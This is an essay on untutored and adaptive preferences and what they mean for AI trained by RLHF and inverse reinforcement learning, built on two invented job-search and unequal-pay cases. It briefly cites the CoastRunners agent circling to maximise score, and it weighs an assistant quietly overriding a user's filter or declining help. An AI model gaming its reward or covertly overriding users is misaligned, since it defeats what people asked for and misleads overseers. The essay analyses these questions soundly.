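# Untutored and Adaptive Preferences: When Stated Desires Should Not Be Served, and What This Means for AI That Learns Them

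## Two ways a stated preference can mislead

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a request, a rating or an answer to a question. Helpers rely on stated preferences most of the time, usually with good reason, since people tend to know more about their own lives than a helper does. But some stated preferences are poor guides to what would be good for the person. A preference is untutored when the person lacks the information or experience to judge what they are asking for, perhaps because they have never encountered the alternatives. An adaptive preference is one that a person has fitted to a restricted set of options, so that they stop wanting what they cannot have.

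Philosophers and economists discussed these defects largely in debates about utilitarianism and poverty. The defects now also matter for AI design, because developers commonly train AI systems on human preferences to make them helpful.

### Two invented cases

The two people described here are hypothetical. In the relocation case, a man who has never lived outside his town is looking for work and tells an AI assistant to hide every job elsewhere. He may have good reasons, such as a sick parent or a wife who likes her own job. But he is ruling out every other place without having lived in any of them. If the assistant obeys, it also hides the advertisements that might have changed his mind.

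In the wage case, a woman whose employers have always paid her less than men for the same work asks an assistant to help her get longer hours. She says her rate is fine. She may have judged, correctly, that her employer will agree to more hours but never to a rise. Or she may not want the men's rate because she has never thought of it as something she could have.

The man lacks knowledge that a helper could supply. An assistant could compare the pay for a job two hours away with the rent there, or he could spend a month in another town. If he still said no, he would at least know what he was turning down. The same help may not change the woman's preference. If told what the men earn, she may answer that she has known it for years. She might even cover for a colleague at the higher rate for a month, then go back to the old one without feeling that she had lost anything that was hers. A helper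 who assumes that every mistaken request comes from a lack of facts can therefore help the man, but perhaps not the woman.

### The fox and the grapes

The usual illustration of adaptation is Aesop's fable of the fox who fails to reach some grapes and declares them sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable. In the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), he poses a problem for utilitarians, who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On their theory, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects never to get them. Elster opens the chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox's response was better than complaining. It is a fair question, and a defender of the woman in the wage case could ask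 it too.

The fable fits adaptation only roughly, as the philosopher Richard Holton remarks in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. A fox who believes that sweet grapes are sour is mistaken, and tasting one would correct him. But a fox who has stopped wanting grapes has made no mistake, and he could taste one, agree that it was sweet, and still not want it. Real cases may well mix the two. If the woman believes that the men earn what she earns, she is partly in the position of the mistaken fox, and seeing one of their payslips would help correct that belief.

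She also differs from both foxes because she may never have wanted the higher rate. Elster's sour grapes are one type of adaptation, in which a person unconsciously gives up a wish they cannot fulfil, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, also counts preferences formed within a narrow set of options from the start, and argues that many of these are rational and worth pursuing. Most people have at some point stopped longing for a house they could not afford, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. So calling a preference adaptive does not by itself show that anything is wrong with it, and what makes some adaptive preferences defective is disputed.

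### Three questions that need separate answers

A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices. An informed preference is what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Deference is when a helper acts on the stated preference as it stands. A correction is any departure from deference for the person's own sake, from adding a sentence of unasked information to overriding the request. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, or acting against their will, for their own good.

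People arguing about faulty preferences often conflate three questions: whether satisfying the preference makes the person better off, whether others should satisfy it, and whether anyone may act against it.

The simplest desire-satisfaction theory of well-being holds that a person fares well to the extent that they get what they desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, asks which desires such a theory should count. He separates wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, where a person is disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. The woman plainly wants longer hours in the behavioural sense, but it is harder to tell whether the hours attract her or only the money does. Objective list theories, one of the rivals that *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) describes, hold that goods such as health,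 education and friendship make a life go better whether or not the person prefers them.

What benefits a person can differ from what others owe them. A man might be happier if the family next door gave up its religion, but nobody owes him that. Even if his filter makes the man in the relocation case no better off, an assistant may still owe it to him because the job search is his.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for when acting against someone's preference is paternalistic. The person acting must interfere with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe it will promote the other's good. An assistant that quietly left some distant jobs in the man's results after he asked it to hide them would meet these conditions. If it hid them all and mentioned once that there had been forty, it would hardly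 be interfering.

In Mill's example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. Similar reasoning might justify a pause in the relocation case, where it is unclear what the man knows. It helps less in the wage case. If the woman already knows the men's rate, the remaining disagreement is about what she ought to want, and only a strong paternalist, in the encyclopedia's terms, thinks it legitimate to interfere with a person's ends as well as their means.

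A critic who shows that the woman's contentment is adaptive has therefore answered, at most, the question about her welfare. The critic needs a further argument to show that a helper need not serve her request, and another to show that anyone may work against it.

### How a system learns what people prefer

To train a system on preferences, developers have to turn them into numbers. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function is the rule that scores each outcome. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted.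 Researchers therefore estimate the reward function from what people do or how they rate things.

Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The researcher records what a person does, assumes that the person is choosing well by their own lights, and has an algorithm search for scores under which those actions come out best. Many different reward functions usually fit the same actions, which Ng and Russell treated as a central difficulty. Later models also allow for slips. The most common of them, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, ties the probability of a choice c to its expected utility:

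P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

With β at zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they pick the best option more and more reliably.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from ratings. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. An average answer took three to five seconds. One neural network learned to score clips in a way that predicted the answers, while another learned to act so as to raise the predicted score. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers of language models follow the same two steps, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls reward modelling and fine-tuning, with pairs of written answers in place of the clips. The scores r usually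 come from this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Suppose that 80 of every 100 raters prefer an answer that only helps the woman ask for longer hours (A) to one that also brings up her pay rate (B). The formula reproduces that share when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and fine-tuning then pushes the assistant towards A. The gap would be the same whether the raters had thought hard about equal pay, had never considered it, or had grown used to unequal pay themselves.

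Both methods inherit any faults in the preferences they learn from, because choices and ratings are their only evidence of what is good, and they are judged by how well they fit that evidence. The only errors they allow for are random ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, and β allows for similar randomness in choices. But untutored and adaptive preferences can be perfectly consistent. If the man turns down distant jobs every time, more data will only strengthen the system's inference that he dislikes them. If he has only ever seen local jobs, his choices contain no information about distant ones.

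Testing the finished system on the same people is a weak safeguard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which workers for the labelling company Scale AI compared samples of a model's text, calls this kind of test perilous. It can show that the model fits the ratings, but not whether the ratings capture what people really care about.

Another problem with RLHF is that the raters are often not the users. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that they had aligned their model to the preferences of hired labellers, and that the labellers' instructions and doing the work as a paid job had influenced those preferences. The woman would therefore get the kind of answer such labellers liked, and the harmful adaptation might be in their preferences rather than hers.

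### Six things a system could align with

If what people say and what they do can both mislead, a developer has to consider what else a system might aim at. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possible targets. All six reappear in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), and a research brief from the IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, also draws on them. The table summarizes his definitions and gives one plausible reading of each for the two invented cases.

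| Target | The system does what... | Relocation case | Wage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Hides every job outside the town, even one a street past the boundary | Helps her ask for longer hours |
| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | Hides jobs that would require a move, and perhaps keeps remote work | Helps with the hours, as a way to a larger weekly income |
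| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Shows jobs like those he has applied for, all of them local | Seeks more work at the rate she has always accepted |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | Estimates what he would ask for if he knew life elsewhere | Estimates whether she would accept the rate if she knew the men's pay and her chances of a rise |
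| Interests | is objectively best for the person | Shows distant jobs if a move would improve his life | Looks for equal pay, perhaps along with the hours |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | May keep the filter out of respect for his choice | May raise the pay gap as a matter of fairness |

Gabriel finds a problem with each target he considers. Systems that follow instructions literally run into the problem King Midas had when the golden touch he asked for turned his food to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. Following a person's intentions is better, but a person can intend something clearly and still be misinformed.

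Revealed preferences are attractive because a system can observe them, but Gabriel makes three objections to relying on them. First, people prefer things that harm them, because they do not foresee the harm, are addicted, discount the future too steeply or want to hurt themselves. Second, people have preferences about how others behave, for instance about a stranger's sexuality, and some of these are malicious. Third, preferences are adaptive, and Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how readily people with few opportunities reconcile themselves to deprivation. Gabriel thinks an AI system that responded to such preferences, even in combination with expressed intentions, could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

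Adaptation seems the most troublesome of the three for anyone who hopes to catch bad preferences by cross-checking. In the wage case, the woman's request, intention and work history all agree, so a system that compared them would find nothing wrong.

Relying on informed preferences would remove many errors that come from poor information or poor reasoning. But someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, and, as Gabriel notes, a fully informed person may still want to harm himself or others. The filter's effect on adapted preferences is less clear. Gabriel describes adapted people as mistaken about what they are entitled to hope for, and information might correct that mistake. But if the woman knows what she is entitled to and still wants no more than she has, the filter may not change her preference.

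Aligning AI with people's interests avoids that difficulty but requires a theory of what is good for people. Knowing someone's interests also does not settle what they may do, since theft can be in the thief's interest. Aligning AI with values leaves open whose values should count. Gabriel favours an approach based on fair principles that combine several of the targets.

These difficulties have led to five main views of what a helper owes a person whose preference may be untutored or adaptive. Defenders of deference would serve the stated preference, arguing that the life is the person's own and that a helper is likely to be a worse judge of it. Others would serve what the person would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well. Elster and those who follow him look at how a preference formed, and give it less weight if a lack of options produced it without the person's awareness.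 Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would consider the person's well-being rather than their preferences, and in particular their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold an AI assistant to standards for its role, which the people with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on.

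## The case for serving the preferences people state

Defenders of deference can admit that people often want things that are bad for them. In the relocation case, a friend who tells the man he is about to miss the best job of his life may well be right. But defenders of deference deny that being right entitles the friend, or an assistant, to act against what the man asked for. They have four separate arguments, based on respect, knowledge, welfare and power, and a critic who refutes one still has to answer the other three.

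### Respect for the person who decides

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral", was not a sufficient reason. Mill thought others could argue with the adult, or even beg them to reconsider, but not compel them.

As a utilitarian, Mill defended liberty for its results. Others object to paternalism even when its results are good. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, describes a common complaint that paternalists treat adults who can run their own lives like children. The philosopher James Griffin, quoted by Qizilbash (2021) in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, wrote that he would not let someone else take charge of his life even if he kept making a mess of it and they could do better. For Griffin, deciding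 for oneself is part of a good human life and valuable in itself.

The man in the relocation case knows that other towns exist and that he has never lived in one. If an assistant kept asking him to reconsider, it would be treating his decision as a fault to correct.

Respecting people is complicated, though, because their choices and preferences can differ. Grill's *Respect for what?* points out that a person may choose one thing, prefer another, and want a third if someone corrected their false beliefs. Nobody plausibly has a right to walk unknowingly into an empty lift shaft. Grill argues that both choices and preferences deserve respect, with extra weight for preferences that are informed and coherent. Even a mistaken choice deserves some respect because it is the person's own, much as someone who blamelessly knocks over a badly placed vase should perhaps still help pick up the pieces.

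If Grill is right, respecting a request involves more than following its wording. Suppose the man forgot that the town boundary runs behind the railway station, and his filter hides a warehouse job one street beyond the boundary. An assistant that showed him the job would go against his choice but probably not his preference.

### What outsiders do not know

Mill also argued that ordinary men and women know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so a public that interferes in private conduct will probably do so in the wrong place. An adviser could follow the man's job search for a month without learning that his brother drinks, or that he promised his father he would keep the house.

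Behavioural economists have challenged this claim. Diners are more drawn to food at eye level near the start of a cafeteria queue, whether or not they would pick it on reflection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler concluded that planners should use such effects for people's benefit, for example by putting fruit where the cakes used to be. They called this approach libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what would make them better off by their own judgment, without removing any options. They considered a decision poor if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control.

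In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman replied that to improve on a person's choices, a planner would have to know what the person really prefers, how strong their biases are, how the biases interact, and what the person already does to keep them in check. All of this varies from person to person. A man who loses his evenings to daydreaming about jobs he will never take might set the relocation filter to keep that habit in check. An assistant that worked around the filter to correct his judgement would undo a correction he had already made.

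Qizilbash also objects that planners are as prone to error as the people they plan for, so the psychological findings count against planners too. Qizilbash considers the standard of perfect choice far too demanding, because almost every decision falls short of it and would therefore be open to interference. People can choose well without choosing perfectly, as an experienced chess player does when making better moves than a novice. Qizilbash adds that a nudge that shapes what people choose may reduce their control over their lives even though it forbids nothing. Sunstein replies that critics exaggerate the importance of autonomy, which consequentialists must sometimes trade against other goods, and that a general presumption against interference fails when one looks at particular cases.

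A more radical critic, the economist Robert Sugden, rejects the search for hidden preferences. Thoma (2020) explains that many behavioural economists accept that people choose inconsistently but still credit them with consistent "latent" preferences, and use these to measure their welfare. Sugden proposes to measure opportunity instead, so that people gain whenever they have a strictly larger set of options, whatever they go on to choose. In a paper on paternalism and enterprise, he argues that entrepreneurs do people a service by anticipating what they will want when they act, even if it differs from what they approved when they were planning.

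By this measure, a filter that the man can switch off is a gain, because he can now search the whole country or only his own town, and before he could only search the whole country. This is true whether or not his preference is untutored.

Sugden addresses his proposals to individuals as directors of their own lives, and thinks that anyone who bases morality on agreement between such individuals must reject paternalism. Qizilbash doubts that this is true in general. In John Rawls's theory, people choose their society's principles of justice without knowing what position they will have in it, and Rawls thought they would agree to let others override them when their reason fails. An individual can also consent in advance. If the man told his assistant in January to argue with him whenever he ruled out a job because of distance, and he ruled one out in June, he would already have consented to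 the assistant's arguing with him.

Some defenders of nudging claim that paternalism is inevitable, because any cafeteria has to put something first. They add that if preferences are inconsistent, somebody must decide which to honour. *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* disputes this, arguing that markets already operate on a defensible, non-paternalistic principle. Qizilbash argues more simply that even if someone must arrange the options, they need not do so for people's own good. An assistant must list jobs in some order, but if it sorts them by date, it influences the man's choice without trying to improve it.

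The argument from knowledge is weaker against an AI assistant than against a government. An assistant with a year of the man's messages may have information about him that no official could, and it can ask him for more. It also has more information than he does about rents and wages in other towns. Mill's claim was about a person's own feelings and circumstances. It supports deferring to the man about what matters to him, but gives no reason to withhold facts he has never had.

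### Why a harmful desire can still count

Critics of desire theories of well-being often cite ill-informed desires as counterexamples. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes a thirsty person who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Drinking would be bad for this person, so it seems that well-being cannot consist in satisfying actual desires. Many philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if informed.

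Heathwood thinks the critics have confused two ways something can be bad for a person. Something is bad in itself if it makes a life worse apart from its consequences. It is bad overall if the person would have been better off without it, counting all its consequences. To separate the two, he compares the few minutes in which the person drinks, before any illness begins, with the same minutes if they had stayed thirsty. The person is better off during those minutes if they drink. The drink is bad only overall, because it causes an illness that later frustrates many other desires.

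In the simple theory Heathwood defends, each satisfied desire adds its intensity to the person's welfare, and each frustrated desire subtracts it. Suppose the man in the relocation case has three relevant desires. He wants to live in the town he knows (intensity 5), to do the work he trained for (4), and to stop worrying about money (3). The only job in town is badly paid and outside his trade, while a job two hours away would satisfy the second and third desires.

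- If he stays: 5 − 4 − 3 = −2
- If he moves: −5 + 4 + 3 = +2

Staying satisfies his strongest desire, which is worth 5 points to him, but leaves him 4 points worse off than moving would. Under the theory, his choice is therefore a mistake based only on desires he already has, without considering what he would want if he were better informed.

The result depends on how he would feel after moving. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted. If the man moved and his wish to be at home faded to 1, his total would be −1 + 4 + 3 = +6. If homesickness raised it to 10, his total would be −3, and staying would have been slightly better for him. He has never lived anywhere else, so he and his assistant can only guess which would happen.

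The value of the filter itself is less clear. The 2005 theory counts only desires for things people want for their own sake, and the man presumably wants the filter as a means to something else, such as a quieter search. Heathwood later doubted that restriction. A father who longs to see top marks on his son's report seems to benefit when he sees them, even if he wants them only for what they lead to.

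Heathwood's defence supports deference by removing a popular reason for ignoring the desires people actually have. It also implies that a person loses some welfare when we refuse to satisfy one of their desires, and any correction must outweigh that loss. But, as Heathwood says, a theory of welfare does not settle what anyone morally ought to do. And if the man would gain 4 points by moving, concern for his welfare is a reason to try to talk him into it. The defender of deference has to reply that we lack the knowledge to make such corrections, since nobody can observe the numbers 5, 4 and 3 in a real job search.

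### One standard for millions of people

Mill valued variety and thought people needed room to try different ways of living. Ordinary advice leaves plenty of room because advisers disagree. Even if one uncle tells every young man to leave, another tells them all to stay.

When an assistant has millions of users, a single rule set by its developer can affect many people at once. Suppose a million people ask it to hide distant jobs, and the developer decides that most such requests come from inexperience and has the assistant press all of them to look further afield. Even if that advice is right for four in five of them, it is wrong for 200,000 people. And because the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction, a town could lose much of its workforce to a rule that nobody there chose.

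Consequentialists have their own reason to worry about rules this broad. The economist John Harsanyi thought that satisfying people's informed preferences is what benefits them, but he would have allowed coercion for a person's own good only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage". He thought it better to live in a society that leaves people a good deal of free choice. Qizilbash suggests that Harsanyi would have resisted widespread nudging for similar reasons.

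Planners may also be self-interested or malign, as Qizilbash notes. A recruitment firm that earns a fee for each worker who relocates would welcome an assistant that treated preferences for local work as suspect. An employer who gave staff an assistant might prefer it to treat discussions of pay as upsetting for them. Neither would be acting paternalistically, since neither would be acting for the user's good, but both could claim to be. Deference is easier to check, because the man can see whether distant jobs appear in his results. He cannot easily tell whether someone else's view of his welfare is sincere.

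But deference does not remove the danger. A company that can influence what people ask for doesn't need to override them. An advertiser, for example, can create a desire and then serve it.

### When help becomes paternalism

A helper can accept all of these arguments and still speak up. Mill's example of the man on the bridge shows how much intervention a defender of deference can allow. Mill wrote that if there is no time to warn the man, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But where harm is possible rather than certain, Mill held that only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Others should then warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

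Staying in one's home town looks much more like a risk than a certain harm, so under Mill's rule the assistant may warn the man about what he could be missing, and should then do as he asks.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a general position from the bridge case. Soft paternalism, in his sense, protects people from the harmful consequences of choices that are not voluntary, and leaves voluntary choices alone whatever their consequences. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the person knows the facts and chooses freely. For Feinberg, a choice is fully voluntary when a person makes it without coercion, knowing the relevant facts, in a settled state of mind, by sound reasoning and after careful thought. Few decisions meet all those conditions, so he treated voluntariness as a matter of degree.

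That means soft paternalism can justify more interference than it appears to. Begon observes that everyone sometimes falls short of the conditions, and that some people like to decide on impulse and would resent any attempt to protect them from it. An existing mistrust of certain groups can also influence where soft paternalists set the threshold for a voluntary choice, and Begon has argued elsewhere against assuming that marginalised people's preferences are merely adaptive. An assistant that questions the woman in the wage case about her rate might not question a well-paid man who wanted more hours.

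It also matters whether an intervention corrects a person's means or disputes their ends. If someone cares more about safety than convenience, a law that makes them wear a seat belt corrects only their means. If the man wants to see his mother every day, a job twenty minutes away may let him do that, and the filter is a poor means to his end. But if he wants to live and work in that town, a helper who wants him to leave is disputing his end.

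The two can be hard to tell apart. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes Mr R., a patient paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident, who asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request, which would interfere with Mr R.'s present end but appeal to values he has long lived by. Ben-Moshe finds this easier to justify than imposing society's values on him. Even so, if Mr R. has discussed the matter over a long period and still wants to die, Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants. A helper could use the same reasoning in the wage case if the woman had once demanded the men's rate and later stopped, but not if she never wanted it, because she would then have no earlier view to appeal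 to.

A helper who doubts a request has five main options besides granting it. The table classifies them by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's three conditions: interference, lack of consent, and concern for the person's own good.

| Act | Example in the relocation case | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Saying once that the filter hides forty jobs | Usually not: he keeps every option and can ignore the remark |
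| Asking | Asking whether he would consider a job within commuting distance | No, unless the assistant withholds help until he gives the answer it wants |
| Offering a trial | Suggesting a week with the filter off, or a month in another town | No, if he can refuse; yes, if he must accept to get the filter |
| Declining to help | Refusing to set the filter because he might regret it | Disputed |
| Overriding | Slipping distant jobs into his results after he said no | Yes: it defeats his choice, against his will, for his good |

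Not everyone would accept the verdict on informing. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, lists warnings and reminders as forms of libertarian paternalism, alongside automatic enrolment. The dispute is partly about definitions, because Sunstein and Thaler use "paternalism" for any attempt to influence people's choices for their own good. But giving information can also be interference under the narrower definition. Ben-Moshe counts manipulation and deliberate misinformation as interference, and an assistant that described only the pleasant side of city life would be manipulating the man even if every sentence was true. If it reminded him about the hidden jobs every morning, it would in effect be refusing his request.

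Whether declining to help is paternalistic depends on what makes paternalism wrong. If it is wrong because it interferes, a refusal that leaves the man free to scroll past the distant jobs himself is hardly paternalistic. The refusal is more paternalistic if the assistant is his only way to see the job listings. Ben-Moshe's definition of paternalism explicitly covers omissions. Other philosophers, as Begon explains, think the wrong lies in the helper's insulting motive, which is distrust of the person's ability to choose well. For them, the refusal is paternalistic even if the man can easily get around it. A helper who declines for someone else's sake, for example because the man wants help with a forged reference, is not being paternalistic.

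Mill's version of deference allows others to volunteer information, ask questions and make offers, as long as the person's answer is final. It is easier to defend than a version that would let the man walk onto the unsafe bridge without warning him.

### Deference as a design for AI

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. In his proposal, the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Russell wanted machines to learn what each person prefers, and to expect people to differ, rather than adopt their developers' ideals.

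Under Russell's proposal, as under deference, nobody else's standard should replace the person's own. But Russell's machine serves the preferences it infers, which may differ from what the person requests. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, played some moves that ensured his defeat, and Russell points out that it would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. Similarly, a machine might infer that the man in the relocation case wants a good job and has chosen a bad way to look for one.

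While the machine is unsure what he prefers, it has a reason to ask him and to let him correct it, but that reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If it became almost certain that he would prefer the distant job, Russell's principle would favour showing him the job despite the filter, unless he also had a strong preference for deciding such things himself. Someone who defends deference out of respect would want the machine to honour the filter even then.

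Arguments for personalised alignment are closer to the argument from power. Developers who use RLHF have usually fitted one reward function to many people's ratings. This favours the majority's taste and lets the developer decide whose ratings count. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues considered letting each user's feedback shape the model instead, within limits set by governments and companies. They saw benefits for people whose needs differ from the average, but also risks, including dependence, loss of privacy and polarisation.

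A personalised assistant would soon learn that the man dislikes hearing about distant jobs, and would stop mentioning them. If the woman changed the subject whenever pay came up, it would stop mentioning pay too. This might be a courtesy to the man, but it could mean that nobody mentions the men's rate to the woman again.

### What deference leaves alone

Deferring to the stated preference works fairly well in the relocation case. The assistant sets the filter, tells him once how many jobs it hides, perhaps asks about commuting, and makes the filter easy to turn off. If he is making a mistake, he can discover it later and search again. He may miss out on a good job in the meantime, which is a real loss, but it falls mostly on him and the decision was his.

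In the wage case, the assistant mentions what the men earn, and the woman replies that she knows and that her rate is fine. The assistant then helps her write to her employer about longer hours, and all four arguments seem to support this. The decision is hers, and she knows her employer. If she has no desire for equal pay, then on Heathwood's account she suffers no frustration from going without it. He remarks that someone who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off not craving it. Nor does he think that a desire's questionable origin makes satisfying it any less good for the person. Someone who buys a gadget because of a late-night advertisement and stays pleased with it is better off with it. And an assistant that pressed every contented worker to demand more would be using the kind of power that defenders of deference fear.

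Suppose, though, that she earns 15 an hour while the men earn 18, and that she goes from 30 hours a week to 40. Her weekly pay rises from 450 to 600, so the assistant has done exactly what she asked. But men working the same hours would earn 540 and then 720, so her employer now underpays her by 120 a week instead of 90. At the men's rate, she could have earned 600 in a little over 33 hours.

Heathwood's theory can account for part of this loss. If she wants time with her children, or more money than the extra hours bring in, the lower rate frustrates those desires and is bad for her overall. But the theory gives no weight to the inequality itself, since she doesn't mind it.

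A defender of deference has a good but limited reply. The employer is the one doing wrong, and Mill's defense of liberty does not protect him, because he is harming someone else. A legislature can require equal pay without claiming to know what any woman ought to want. The woman's acceptance of lower pay may also hold down the pay of her female colleagues, and an assistant that raised this for their sake would not be acting paternalistically.

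These remedies, however, depend on someone objecting. A union that acts only on its members' complaints will do nothing for members who have none, and a legislator who waits for voters to ask for equal pay may wait a long time where women have stopped expecting it. If an assistant serving a million such women also acts only on what they ask for, it will help them all get longer hours without raising their rate of pay.

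## The case for serving the preferences people would have if informed

A helper who doubts a stated preference could instead serve the preference the person would have if informed. The standard would still come from the person, so this view keeps much of the appeal of deference while letting the helper correct mistakes.

Ignorance can make people want the wrong things or keep them from wanting the right ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple but doesn't want any because they have never tasted it. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, imagines Dave, an unhappy loner who has never thought of getting a cat, though one would make him much happier. Dave needs new information rather than correction, because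 he believes nothing false about cats. The man in the relocation case may likewise have no mistaken opinion of the town two hours away, because he has never thought about it.

### From experienced judges to informed desires

Mill proposed an early version of the idea that relied on real people. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others. His only requirement for a competent judge was experience of both pleasures being compared. If all or almost all such judges decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that morality requires it, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides.

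An assistant could apply Mill's test by asking people who have lived both in a town like the man's and somewhere larger. Their answers would be useful, but most of them moved because they wanted to, and the man may not resemble them. Mill also knew that people can lose the ability to judge. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", and thought that people often settle for lower pleasures because those are the only ones they can get or still enjoy.

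Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing a person's desires by how that same person would respond to the facts. In this procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person pictures the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, without a therapist, at times when the facts could make a difference. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it. As Velleman (1988) explains, Brandt counted only effects that come from the content of the information and bear on particular desires. If a man who wanted to move read so many rental listings that he grew sick of everything, his loss of interest in moving would not show that the desire was irrational.

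Brandt limited the facts to those that the science of the person's day had established. Loeb (1995) objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. A smoker in 1920 could have known all the accepted medicine of the time and still wanted cigarettes.

Harsanyi idealised the person's reasoning and mood as well as their information. In a 1977 paper, he distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong passing emotions. True preferences are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, after reasoning with the greatest possible care, in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If the man set his filter on the evening after a humiliating interview in the city, the setting would show his manifest preference but perhaps not his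 true one.

Harsanyi also refused to count preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice when adding up what is good for society. That exclusion is a moral judgement about which preferences deserve weight.

### Railton's advisor

Brandt and Harsanyi asked what a person would want once informed. This causes trouble when becoming informed changes the person a great deal. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self wants to spend the evening on a hard problem, but that doesn't mean a hard problem would improve the labourer's evening.

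The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this difficulty in *Moral Realism* (1986) by turning the informed self into an advisor. Take an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and faultless reasoning about how to reach his ends. Railton calls the result A+. On his account:

*X is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's actual condition and circumstances, would want A to want X.*

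His example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, although he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids. He doesn't need the fluids himself, but taking all of this into account, he would want Lonnie to want them.

The advisor form improves on the earlier theories because A+ no longer needs many things that A still needs. A+ wants no more information because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to seek some. In the relocation case, A+ would know every town in the country thoroughly and might feel at home in any of them, while the actual man would arrive knowing nobody. A+ would ignore this loneliness when choosing where he himself would like to live, but he cannot ignore it when he considers what the man should want.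 Murphy (1999) notes that Railton is the only one of the main theorists of this kind who relies on desires about what to desire.

Railton thought the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. This makes the theory easier to use, because a helper can look directly for such facts, such as signs of dehydration, without having to imagine a perfect mind in detail.

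Shemmer objects that the advisor has to adjust his own desires to suit someone in a different position, and Railton gives no standard for doing so. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would think that A+ perversely wanted A to suffer, not that hard work was good for A. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent seems natural but would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that Railton's account either struggles to explain why the advisor's wishes should have any authority over the person or becomes circular.

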